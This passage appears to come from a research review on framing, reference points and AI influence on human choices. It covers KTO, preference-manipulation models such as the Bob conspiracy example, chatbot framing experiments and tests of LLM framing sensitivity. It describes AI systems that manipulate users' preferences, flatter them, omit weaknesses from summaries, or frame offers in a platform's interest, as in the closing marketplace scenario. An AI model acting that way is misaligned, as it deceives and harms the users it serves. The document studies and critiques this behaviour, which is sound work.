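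The reference point in KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is a design choice, not a measurement of the people who gave the labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against all the answers the model might give. In practice, they estimate the reference point, z₀, from answers matched with the wrong prompts, and in some cases they recommend setting it to zero. The weights on desirable and undesirable answers are both 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion.

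KTO still matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization, a leading method that learns from comparisons, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Removing the reference point, z₀, lowered scores by 4.0 points on a set of math problems and 3.6 on a set of reasoning tasks. This drop is evidence that the reference point helps training, but not that users judge responses against it. KTO may instead perform well because the flat ends of the curve keep the model from learning mislabeled examples.

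Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a result that recalls the designer's refusal. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all comparisons between those answers unchanged, but it can turn losses into gains if the reference point stays fixed. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B may like both or dislike both, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

Later researchers have mostly used KTO as a training technique. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends it to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) applies it to the factual accuracy of reasoning models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a different baseline, which also rests on an assumption, namely that people judge what happened against the best outcome that could have happened.

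### When a system changes the preferences it serves

In the cases so far, the system has had a wrong or incomplete picture of a person, but it can also change her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting the AI's actions alter the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates outcomes and so would include her reference point.

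In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates seeing one at −100, but once he believes in them he rates it at +100. A system that maximizes his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that always uses his initial ratings has no incentive to convert him, but if he already believes in them at the start, it will keep him believing. Retraining it regularly may not help, because Bob may express the same preference again.

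Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either reward undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. They liken ordinary RLHF to scoring everything by the person's final view, which gives the system an incentive to influence that view.

One of their own proposals defines influence as acceptable if every version of the person that could come about rates the system's behavior at least as highly as doing nothing. Helping the designer sign a contract that pays $1,300 or $900 would pass, because she prefers it from all three reference points. If the client's email describes the original contract relative to $1,000 and she would refuse it without help, an assistant that leads her to sign fails the test, because the version of her who counts from $1,000 prefers the fixed fee. If the email counts from $1,150, an assistant that leads her to refuse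 fails instead. The test therefore prevents the assistant from reversing the choice she would make based on whichever wording reached her first.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice and may be the only behavior that passes. They also assume that the system already knows how the person's preferences change, which is hard to learn because of the identification problem.

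Kanwal and Tran object that a rule which so often recommends inaction gives little guidance, since any system people use will influence them. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, explicitly models framing at each step, along with the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, and the AI's action. Framing is part of an interaction structure, which also covers how the AI presents information. They attribute the action to the AI and the interaction structure to designers and institutions. That division suits an app with fixed menus better than a chatbot, which produces its wording as it answers.

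They would accept influence that meets five conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** it does not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she does not strongly regret the result when she looks back.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
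- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual errors behind her preferences do not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Framing could influence a choice while still satisfying several of these conditions. A description can be accurate whether its reference point is $1,000 or $1,150, so both versions can satisfy epistemic integrity. The designer may also endorse her choice afterwards because the assistant's descriptions have shaped the preferences she uses to judge it. Bounded influence could rule out that change, but it would not rule out a frame that determines her choice on one contract without changing her preferences.

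Even a lasting change is hard to judge. Suppose that after a year of descriptions that put the secure amount first, the designer's chance of signing a standard test offer has fallen from 45 to 30 percent, when it would have stayed at 45 under the baseline policy. The shift is 15 percentage points, but the framework sets no threshold for how large a shift is too large. It also doesn't specify the baseline, which might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that both choices involve value judgments.

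## How much does a chatbot's wording change what people choose?

Framing can mislead a system that learns preferences only if the framing changes what people choose. Most classic framing experiments used written questions. Researchers have now run similar experiments with chatbots. Some of these experiments found large changes in people's choices, while others found none.

### What an assistant controls

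When the designer asks about her offer, an assistant makes at least six decisions about how to present it:

- which baseline to name, such as the fixed fee of $1,000 or the contract's top payment of $1,150
- whether to use gain or loss wording, for example that she keeps at least $900 or that she may give up $100
- what to put first, such as the chance of a bonus or the risk of lower pay
- which options to mention, for instance whether she could ask for a higher fixed fee
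- what to leave out when it summarizes a long contract
- what to talk about before she decides, such as her rent or her ambitions

An assistant is framing a choice when it changes the baseline, the order, or the gain or loss wording but gives the user the same facts. Leaving out an option or a clause goes beyond framing because the user no longer gets the same facts. Many experiments change several of these things at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the wording itself contributes.

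### Naming a status quo

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested the baseline with 1,100 people. Each had a short chat with a chatbot, which then described a hypothetical choice between two options. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, but the researchers had scripted the chat and the description of the choice.

In one scenario, people divided a safety budget between cars and highways. A 60–40 split drew 51 percent of people when the chatbot presented it as the current budget, 23 percent when the chatbot named no current budget, and 14 percent when it presented an even split as the current budget. In another, people chose between two college teaching jobs. Seventy percent chose the more prestigious job when the chatbot presented it as their present job, compared with 53 percent when it presented the other job that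 way. These figures come from people who had an easy chat beforehand, and a more demanding chat changed the results little.

The result for the third scenario, a choice between a moderate-risk and a high-risk investment, is unclear. Pilli and Nallur report that naming a status quo had no effect. But in their published shares, 74 percent of people chose the moderate-risk investment when it was the status quo and 22 percent did when the high-risk one was, which would be the largest effect in the study. Their test appears to compare how many people in each group kept the status quo. Those shares were similar, at 74 and 78 percent, but they would also be similar if the status quo attracted people equally strongly in both groups. Either the published shares contain an error or naming a status quo did change which investment people chose.

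Even the clear results provide little evidence about the effect of wording alone, because the two versions describe different situations. Someone who already works at a college on the east coast would have to cross the country to take the other job. A real assistant can choose which of several true baselines to mention, but it can't turn an offer into the user's present job. This experiment did not test the effect of choosing among true baselines.

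### Framing after an easy or a demanding chat

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) combined the same 1,100 people with 548 new participants, who each faced one of three framing problems. Before the problem, some answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare imaginary musicians by pay, ratings and number of shows, and remember the details.

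The table gives the effects as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two shares. If choices are split about evenly overall, an h of 0.21 corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points between framings, and an h of 0.73 to a gap of about 36.

| Kind of framing | What the chatbot varied | Effect after an easy chat | Effect after a demanding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | The wording of a problem like the disease problem | 0.21 | 0.73 |
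| Attribute | The distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Goal | Whether a choice between car and public transit came with a message about sustainability | 0.23 | 0.57 |

Only the effects of 0.73 and 0.57 were statistically significant. In the goal-framing test, the message about sustainability gave people an additional reason to take public transit, so that effect is not evidence about equivalent descriptions.

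Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to risky-choice and goal framing. This is plausible, since mentally tired people may rely more on first impressions, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each group had only about 45 people, and the paper's margins of error are about half as wide as the first paper's for the same status-quo data. With the wider margins, neither increase would be statistically significant. The average of the two risky-choice effects corresponds to a gap of about 23 points, close to the usual gap in written versions of the disease problem. The simplest reading is that risky-choice framing works about as well in a scripted chat as on paper.

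### Order and omission in summaries

Assistants often summarize things that users don't have time to read. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied AI summaries of Amazon product reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, then again after reading an AI summary and after reading a set of customer reviews. Some saw the summary first, and others saw the reviews first.

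The researchers estimated that a negative summary lowered people's opinion of a product by about 1.5 points when it came before the customer reviews and by 0.6 when it came after them. A positive summary raised it by about 0.3 points when it came first and 0.15 when it came second. The reviews had a similar influence whether they came first or second. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful than the summaries, even though a summary that came first sometimes had more influence.

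Everyone eventually saw both texts, so changing their order can influence opinions. But the study measured how far opinions moved just after each text, and readers who know little about a product have good reason to be swayed by the first text they read. The greater effect of negative summaries resembles loss aversion, but it could have other explanations. The researchers wrote the opposite version of each summary by reversing its claims, for example by making a camera's autofocus slow instead of fast, so the summaries differed in content as well as wording. People who already liked a product also had less room to raise their rating than to lower it.

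In ordinary use, a model may change the tone of a text it summarizes without being asked to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by classifying sources and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. The classification changed in 26.42 percent of cases, averaged across the models tested. In about 10 percent, the summary gave extra weight to the beginning of the source, so a summary of a review that opened with praise and ended with a complaint could leave out the complaint.

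Most of these changes are mild. An earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), put the average at 21.86 percent. In its Amazon review data, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which three of the four models made in 6 to 7 percent of cases and the fourth in 21 percent. Only about 1 to 2 percent of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The researchers used another language model to classify the texts, so some apparent changes may be classification errors.

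In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary and 52 percent after reading the original. The abstract describes this as 32 percent more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points. The researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes of tone, so the average summary presumably has a much smaller effect. No one spent any money, and the models were mostly small or old.

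AI summaries already in use on websites may be biased in a more consistent direction. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen studied 905 hotels on TripAdvisor and report that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, by 0.23 on their sentiment measure and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. In a discussion of the study, Holtz called the result striking but asked whether it would hold under other measures of sentiment. The study compared texts, so it doesn't show how many travelers booked a different hotel.

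The best evidence on real purchases comes from an Asian website that sells cars for about $62,000 on average. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly varied what 152,634 users saw on the site's product pages. Some users saw a review summary that listed strengths and weaknesses, some saw one that listed only strengths, and a control group saw no summary. The site labeled some summaries as AI-generated and others as written by a human editor, and left the rest unlabeled.

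Among summaries without an AI label, leaving out the weaknesses raised requests for a dealer appointment from 2.51 to 2.70 percent but had no clear effect on purchases. Among summaries with the label, leaving out the weaknesses lowered appointment requests from 2.97 to 2.47 percent. But the labeled summaries that included weaknesses led to only 38 purchases, compared with 87 in a group of similar size.

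Choi and colleagues suggest that people see AI as having processed many reviews, so they take both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. They also suggest that loss aversion makes the weaknesses count for more when it is time to pay. That may be right, but a believable warning about a car would also put off a buyer with no loss aversion. The experiment does show that an omission can affect expensive purchases.

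### Chatbots that argue for a side

In a conversation, a chatbot can also keep returning to the considerations that favor one option. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss the US defense budget with one of three chatbots. One argued for lower spending and another for higher spending, both appealing to fiscal responsibility, while the third stayed neutral. Before and after the chat, people used an eight-point scale to rate how much they wanted to cut or raise spending.

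Support for spending fell by 0.44 points among people who used the chatbot that favored cuts and rose by 0.18 among those who used the one that favored increases. It also fell by 0.25 among those who used the neutral chatbot, so arguing for cuts had only a small additional effect, which was not statistically significant. The difference in effect between the chatbot that favored increases and the neutral one was statistically significant.

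Wise and colleagues present this as evidence that framing alone can change people's views, but they also instructed both chatbots to persuade the user. Another 178 people started the study but didn't provide usable data, many because they dropped out or sent too few messages. Those who stayed may have been more open to the conversation.

The study also reports that value-based framing can backfire, moving people away from the position a chatbot argues for, but the evidence for this is thin. After talking to the chatbot that favored cuts, 34 percent of conservatives moved toward higher spending, compared with 26 percent after talking to the neutral chatbot. With 35 people in each group, that is a difference of three people. Among liberals, 11 percent moved toward lower spending after talking to the chatbot that favored increases, compared with 13 percent after talking to the neutral one, so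 they showed no backfire by this measure.

Wise and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). In it, politically biased models shifted how participants divided a budget, even when the bias went against the participants' own party. The models did this by framing issues differently, for example in terms of security or fairness. People who knew more about AI were only slightly less affected.

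### When a model agrees with the user

Even without instructions to favor one side, language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested its effect on 1,510 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger, and most involved small amounts of real money. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first chatted with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for about three minutes.

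The models gave 63 percent more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it, which is a form of emphasis framing. The chats still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 percent of the 249 researchers in a survey had predicted that the chats would push them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the useful information and counterarguments that even slanted advice contained. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had chatted were slightly more accurate.

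In some chats, the researchers instructed the models to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The advice became more one-sided and people's choices converged less, though they ended up no further apart than without a chat. Since the tasks and models were the same, this comparison is the clearest evidence that slant itself affects choices in free conversation. In this experiment, the information in the advice was enough to outweigh the slant.

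### A null result with real money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no effect of advice on donations. About 420 of their 572 participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided without advice.

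People gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, even though people rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors.

The result doesn't rule out an effect of AI advice. The AI group and the group without advice differed by £4.60, but the data are compatible with anything from about £10 less to £1 more. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence of no effect. The evidence that AI and human advice led to similar donations is stronger, with a ratio of 5.2.

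The transcripts help explain the null result. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it recommended an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. It affirmed the user's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. The model adapted to the people it advised, so it put little pressure on them to change their minds.

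Nobody told the model to use a particular frame, so the experiment tested advice in general. The result might have been different if the model had described every pound kept as a loss to the charity, or every pound donated as a loss to the participant.

### Why some studies find effects and others don't

The largest effects come from hypothetical choices, such as the safety budget and the products in the UC San Diego study, perhaps because people are easier to sway when nothing is at stake. But people are also swayed when the stakes are real. The car buyers were spending about $62,000, and Conlon and Schwardmann found effects in tasks that were mostly for money. Maier and colleagues also cite an experiment with real incentives in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a human.

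A better explanation is that some presentations push everyone the same way and others don't. A script gives every reader in a group the same baseline, so its effects add up. In free conversation, a model responds to each user's views, and its effects on different people can cancel out, as opposite reactions did in the exchange experiment in Bonn. If people who planned to donate little gave more after a chat and people who planned to donate a lot gave less, the average donation could stay the same. Conlon and Schwardmann found their effect because they compared people with opposite leanings.

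The strength of a person's existing preference probably matters too. Few people have a firm view on how to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, so naming a current budget can determine their answer. In the donation study, people who received advice had already named an amount, and that amount strongly predicted what they finally gave. Naming it may also have made them less willing to change it. Brooksby and Morozova (2025), in *The What, When and Why of AI Use*, suggest that AI has more influence when a task seems unintuitive or when it can recommend a specific number. They registered their small trial a week before it was due to start, so this claim is a hint rather than a result.

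Researchers have mostly tested framing and free conversation separately. They usually controlled the frame by writing the text themselves or telling the model which side to take. When a model advised people freely, researchers recorded its arguments and recommendations but not which baseline it named or whether it described outcomes as gains or losses. Few studies have let a current model choose its own frame in a decision with real consequences.

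A study could recruit freelancers who have real offers and randomly split them into two groups. An assistant would explain the offers to one group in its own words, while the other group would receive the same facts described relative to a different baseline. The researchers would then record which offers people accepted. Until someone runs an experiment like this, it will remain unclear how often an assistant's ordinary wording determines what a user does.

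## Do language models themselves give different advice when the wording changes?

When the designer asks an assistant about her offer, she might write that the contract pays at least $900, or that it could leave her $100 short of the fixed fee. If the model recommends signing after one description and refusing after the other, her wording has determined the advice, and she may mistake it for an independent opinion. Another freelancer with the same offer could get a different recommendation because he worded his question differently.

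Researchers can test this more directly in models than in people, because they can give the same model both wordings in separate conversations and see whether its answer changes.

### Choosing between gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of lotteries to 20 models and 360 Americans. One pair offered a choice between an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. The loss version turned these gains into losses of the same size. The researchers asked the models each question ten times, and also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice.

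The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, mostly chose the option with the better average payoff. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect payoff maximizer. The choices of conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated at below 0.5. The conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options, to the switch between gains and losses, and to requests for an explanation. Their choices changed sharply when they saw a list of past outcomes instead of stated probabilities, so a freelancer who pastes in a client's payment history might get different advice from one who types in the odds.

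Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain the difference. Ge and colleagues compared two versions of open models such as Qwen2.5-7B, and the version trained for reasoning consistently behaved like the other reasoning models. They compared only three such pairs, and the versions may differ in other ways too.

These results are weaker evidence about framing than they seem, because winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of one outcome. Anyone who switches options when gains become losses also gets a perfect score on the study's measure of frame consistency. A payoff maximizer switches because she prefers an average gain of 4,000 to a sure 3,500, and a sure loss of 3,500 to an average loss of 4,000. Someone who follows prospect theory also switches, but in the opposite direction, from the sure gain to the risky loss. This may be why the human participants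 scored closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones on this measure. The correlations with the payoff maximizer are better evidence, and they show that reasoning models calculate well when a choice can be settled by calculation.

### Advice on important decisions

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of 240 scenarios without changing the facts. The scenarios covered health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of her $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain frame gives a 60 percent chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss frame gives a 40 percent chance that it will not. Each scenario had gain, loss and neutral wordings at four probability levels, which made 2,880 prompts. Seven models had to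 answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

Models gave different recommendations in the gain and loss frames in 32.4 percent of 6,644 matched groups. Each group was one scenario at one probability, put to one model. In 98 percent of these changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". Models switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6 percent of groups. The most common changes from the gain to the loss frame were from "uncertain" to "no" (1,301 groups) and from "yes" to "uncertain" (681 groups). Together these make up 92 percent of the changes, so when loss wording changed the advice, it nearly always made it more cautious.

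People could notice the difference in the answers. Three raters scored 140 pairs without knowing which frame had produced which answer. On a five-point scale, they rated the proposed action as sounding riskier after the loss frame (3.51) than after the gain frame (3.24). They also found the advice more directive after the loss frame.

Random variation explains only a small part of the effect. In another test with 32 scenarios and three models, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts in a more conversational style and ran each one three times. Answers disagreed 7.1 percent of the time across repeats of the same prompt and 34.3 percent of the time between the two frames.

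GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive model in the main test, changing its recommendation in 63.3 percent of groups. GPT-5 changed in 33.4 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6, GPT-4.1-mini in 29.2, Gemini 3 Flash in 23.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.8 and Qwen3-VL-235B in 21.6. A model's figure can depend heavily on the prompts. In the smaller conversational test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 14.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose to 32 percent.

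### Variations on the disease problem

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used the format of the disease problem. Their four scenarios put at risk 600 people, 600 pieces of equipment, 600 hectares of forest, or $600,000 in a reserve fund. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky one saves everything or nothing. Each scenario appeared in both a gain and a loss frame.

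The researchers also tested whether wording matters less when a model has more information. Models either chose without any extra information or could first read up to two, three or four of seven cards about matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows the framing gap for each condition. In every case, models chose the safe option less often under the loss frame.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
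|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 points | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, five of the six gaps are well above the 20 to 30 points typical for people. The gaps usually shrank when the models could read cards, but information alone may not explain this. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so they gave a model that favored it under the loss frame a reason to choose the safe option. The cards also described outcomes as both gains and losses, and the prompt without cards had a different format. The experiment therefore doesn't show that users can protect themselves from framing by giving a model more background.

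Loss wording made these models take more risk, but it made the models in the advice scenarios more cautious. The two results fit different kinds of framing. The disease problem uses risky-choice framing, where loss wording also makes people gamble more. The startup scenario is closer to attribute framing, because the loss wording gives a failure rate for the one action under discussion and so makes it less attractive. We therefore can't predict whether loss wording will make a model's advice bolder or more cautious just from knowing that the model is sensitive to it.

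### Why reasoning models look steady on gambles but not in advice

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always followed the average payoff in the lotteries, but it changed its advice in about a third of the matched groups. GPT-5 changed its advice about as often, although the closely related GPT-5.1 was the most consistent of the leading models on the lotteries. These findings are compatible because the two studies gave the models different tasks.

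In every lottery pair, one option has a higher average payoff, even if the difference is as small as 33 against 32.64. A model that does the arithmetic gets the same answer however the question is worded. The startup scenario gives the chance of a positive outcome but not how much the investor would gain or lose, so the model has to make a judgment, which the wording can influence.

The answer format matters too. A model choosing between two lotteries has to shift a long way before its choice changes, unless it was already undecided. When "uncertain" is also available, a small shift can be enough to change its answer. GPT-5 reversed directly between yes and no in only 1.5 percent of groups, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.2 percent. Counting only direct reversals would make both models look nearly immune to framing in advice as well. It is hard to say how they would have answered without the "uncertain"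 option.

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models scenarios with three options that had the same average payoff but different risks, so calculating the averages could not settle the choice. Two of the models, o3 and a version of Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned at length before answering, but they were no less sensitive to the scenarios' wording than the others. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the averages correctly about 85 percent of the time, yet it still took more risk in the loss-framed versions of a maritime crisis and a border dispute.

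The effect varied widely by topic. In a championship game, the models chose the riskiest strategy 86 percent of the time in the loss version and 1 percent of the time in the gain version. In a business merger, the wording made almost no difference. In a career decision, the effect reversed, and the models chose the safe job 87 percent of the time in the loss version and 42 percent in the gain version. Payne concludes that models learn attitudes to risk from the language people use about each topic.

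But his scenarios changed more than the frame. With two minutes left in the game, the team was tied in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version, which is a good reason to take chances. The loss version of the career scenario mentioned widespread layoffs, which are a good reason to take a secure job. So these results are evidence about context and emphasis, rather than about different descriptions of the same situation.

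The framing effect disappeared when Payne expressed the choices in mathematical notation. The o3 model was indifferent among the options in all 200 runs, and GPT-4o was indifferent in 196 of 200. When he made them choose, both models took the certain option every time. The notation removed the layoffs, the 15-point deficit and the emotional language all at once, so this experiment can't show which of the three had mattered.

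The evidence on reasoning models is still incomplete. Chandramouli and Gernand left them out partly because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. But that finding came from lotteries whose outcomes differed between the gain and loss versions, and in most of them one option was clearly better on average. A better test would give reasoning models the disease problem, where the options have equal averages and only the wording changes.

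### Two ways to reduce the effect

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies that don't require retraining a model. The first, probability canonicalization, rewrites the user's statement in a standard form before the model answers. Whether the user mentions a 60 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance of failure, the model reads that the probability of a positive outcome is 60 percent and the probability of no positive outcome is 40 percent. With this remedy, recommendations changed with the wording 6.7 percent of the time, down from 34.2 percent and close to the 7.1 percent disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt.

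The other remedy keeps the user's wording and adds an instruction for the model to identify both probabilities, base its recommendation on them and on the facts, and ignore whether the wording is positive or negative. The model should also point out any necessary information that is missing. With this instruction, recommendations still changed in 22.8 percent of cases.

Rewriting works better because the two prompts are identical once a program has put both statements into the standard form, so any remaining disagreement should be random variation. The result shows that the procedure works, but not that the model has become less sensitive to framing. The standard form is itself a description, and it always puts the positive outcome first. Zhang and colleagues did not test a standard form with the negative outcome first, which might produce equally consistent but more cautious advice.

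The method also needs a statement with a clear complement. A 60 percent chance of success implies a 40 percent chance of failure, but the designer's remark that she could end up $100 short depends on a baseline. To standardize the remark, a program would have to recover the original payments of $1,000, $1,150 and $900, and she may not have mentioned all of them.

Consistent advice is not necessarily good advice. A model that answered "uncertain" to every question would pass any consistency test without helping anyone, and one that recommended every investment would also pass but could do harm. Zhang and colleagues could not score the quality of the recommendations because most of their scenarios don't specify what the user values or how much she can afford to lose. In such cases, the best response may be to ask the user.

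Removing the user's wording can also remove information. Someone who writes about a 40 percent chance of failure may be worried about losing her savings, and a good adviser would want to know that. A more cautious answer from the model may therefore be reasonable. But her wording is weak evidence of worry, since she may only be repeating a figure from a brochure.

### Do models have a loss aversion of their own?

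Some researchers fit prospect theory to a model's choices and report its λ, as they would for a person. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, did this for seven models using lotteries designed for people. Prospect theory fit two models' choices too poorly for the numbers to mean much. Among the other five, λ ranged from 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B to 4.0 for GPT-5 Mini, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 1.5, compared with a human benchmark of 2.63. The instructions prohibited GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash from calculating average payoffs, so their figures may be a poor guide to how they choose when they are free to calculate. Replacing the numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" also changed the estimates.

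Other researchers have found little loss aversion in models that reason before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a λ of about 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3, measured using bets with an even chance of a gain or a loss. This is the right kind of bet to use, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also points out, because adding bets with only gains or only losses makes λ partly a measure of how consistently a model chooses among losses compared with gains.

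The lotteries used by Ge and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong, because none of them mixes gains with losses. In a lottery with only losses, doubling λ has the same effect on the predictions as doubling the model's decisiveness, meaning how reliably it picks the option it values more. The standard formula gave GPT-5.1 a λ of 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed. They preferred a second formula without λ. For the human participants, the exponent that bends the value function was 0.04 with one formula and 0.87 with the other, although both fitted the choices about equally well.

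Even when λ is measured with suitable bets, it may depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, offered GPT-4o coin-toss bets that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $10. Its average λ was 1.09. After it read the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which puts human loss aversion at almost 2, its λ rose to 1.79. After it read an abstract reporting almost no loss aversion in people, its λ was 1.04. These values lie on both sides of 1.43, the λ at which the designer's decision changes when she counts from $1,000.

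The researchers had told the model to answer using only the information in the abstract, so it may have been following instructions rather than adopting a bias. In another experiment that avoids this problem, they described an invented study in which people were either loss-averse or gain-seeking, then asked each model for its own choices. Qwen2.5-72B had a λ of 1.74 after reading about loss-averse people and about 0.93 after reading about gain-seeking ones. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction but by less. Changing the size of the invented study from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference. An assistant that searches the web before giving advice could similarly pick up an attitude to losses from an article it finds.

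### Familiar test questions

The disease problem appears in many textbooks, so a model may have learned the expected answer, or the expected bias, during training. Chandramouli and Gernand found a possible sign of this. With cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option at least 96.7 percent of the time in every scenario except the outbreak described in terms of deaths, where they chose it 73 and 66 percent of the time. The models may have recognized the textbook problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. Without cards, paraphrasing the scenarios while keeping the same frame also changed some models' framing gaps by as much as 50 points.

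*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on classic problems and edited versions of them. Jev is a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text, so that other software can act on the result. In the classic framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in every run under the gain frame and in 97 percent of runs under the loss frame. In the edited version, it chose the certain option every time.

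Jev's probabilities were much less stable. The loss frame raised the probability Jev assigned to the risky option by about 34 percentage points on average in the classic version but lowered it by about 11 points in the edited version. Such a shift matters if a program acts automatically above some threshold, such as 80 percent, and otherwise refers the case to a person. A test that records only the chosen option can miss it.

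Results on a probability problem show most clearly why testing a model only on familiar questions can be misleading. People often judge someone more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all, which is impossible. Jev answered the classic version of the problem correctly in all 500 runs and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. Across 30 further versions, it was wrong 54 percent of the time. Imperatrice and colleagues don't claim that Jev had memorized the classic version.

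Most of the models in these experiments are also behind the current ones, and none was a leading general-purpose model of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev in the autumn of 2026. Chandramouli and Gernand collected their data in November 2026, but used older models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Newer models may calculate more reliably, which should help with lotteries, but better arithmetic cannot establish how much of her savings the investor can afford to lose.

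## When does choosing a frame become manipulation?

Suppose the designer finds her offer on a freelance marketplace whose operator earns a larger commission on bonus contracts than on fixed fees. The marketplace's assistant tells her that the client will pay up to $1,150. It says the fixed fee would certainly leave her $150 short of that amount, while the bonus contract has an even chance of paying the full $1,150 or leaving her $250 short. All of this is true, and she can work out every payment from it. If she adopts $1,150 as her baseline, she signs the bonus contract, but she would have refused it if the assistant had described the payments relative to $1,000.

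Many people would call this manipulation, but it is hard to say why. The assistant said nothing false, and any wording of the offer might influence her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from ordinary life, in which someone keeps another person off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes.

### Four accounts of manipulation

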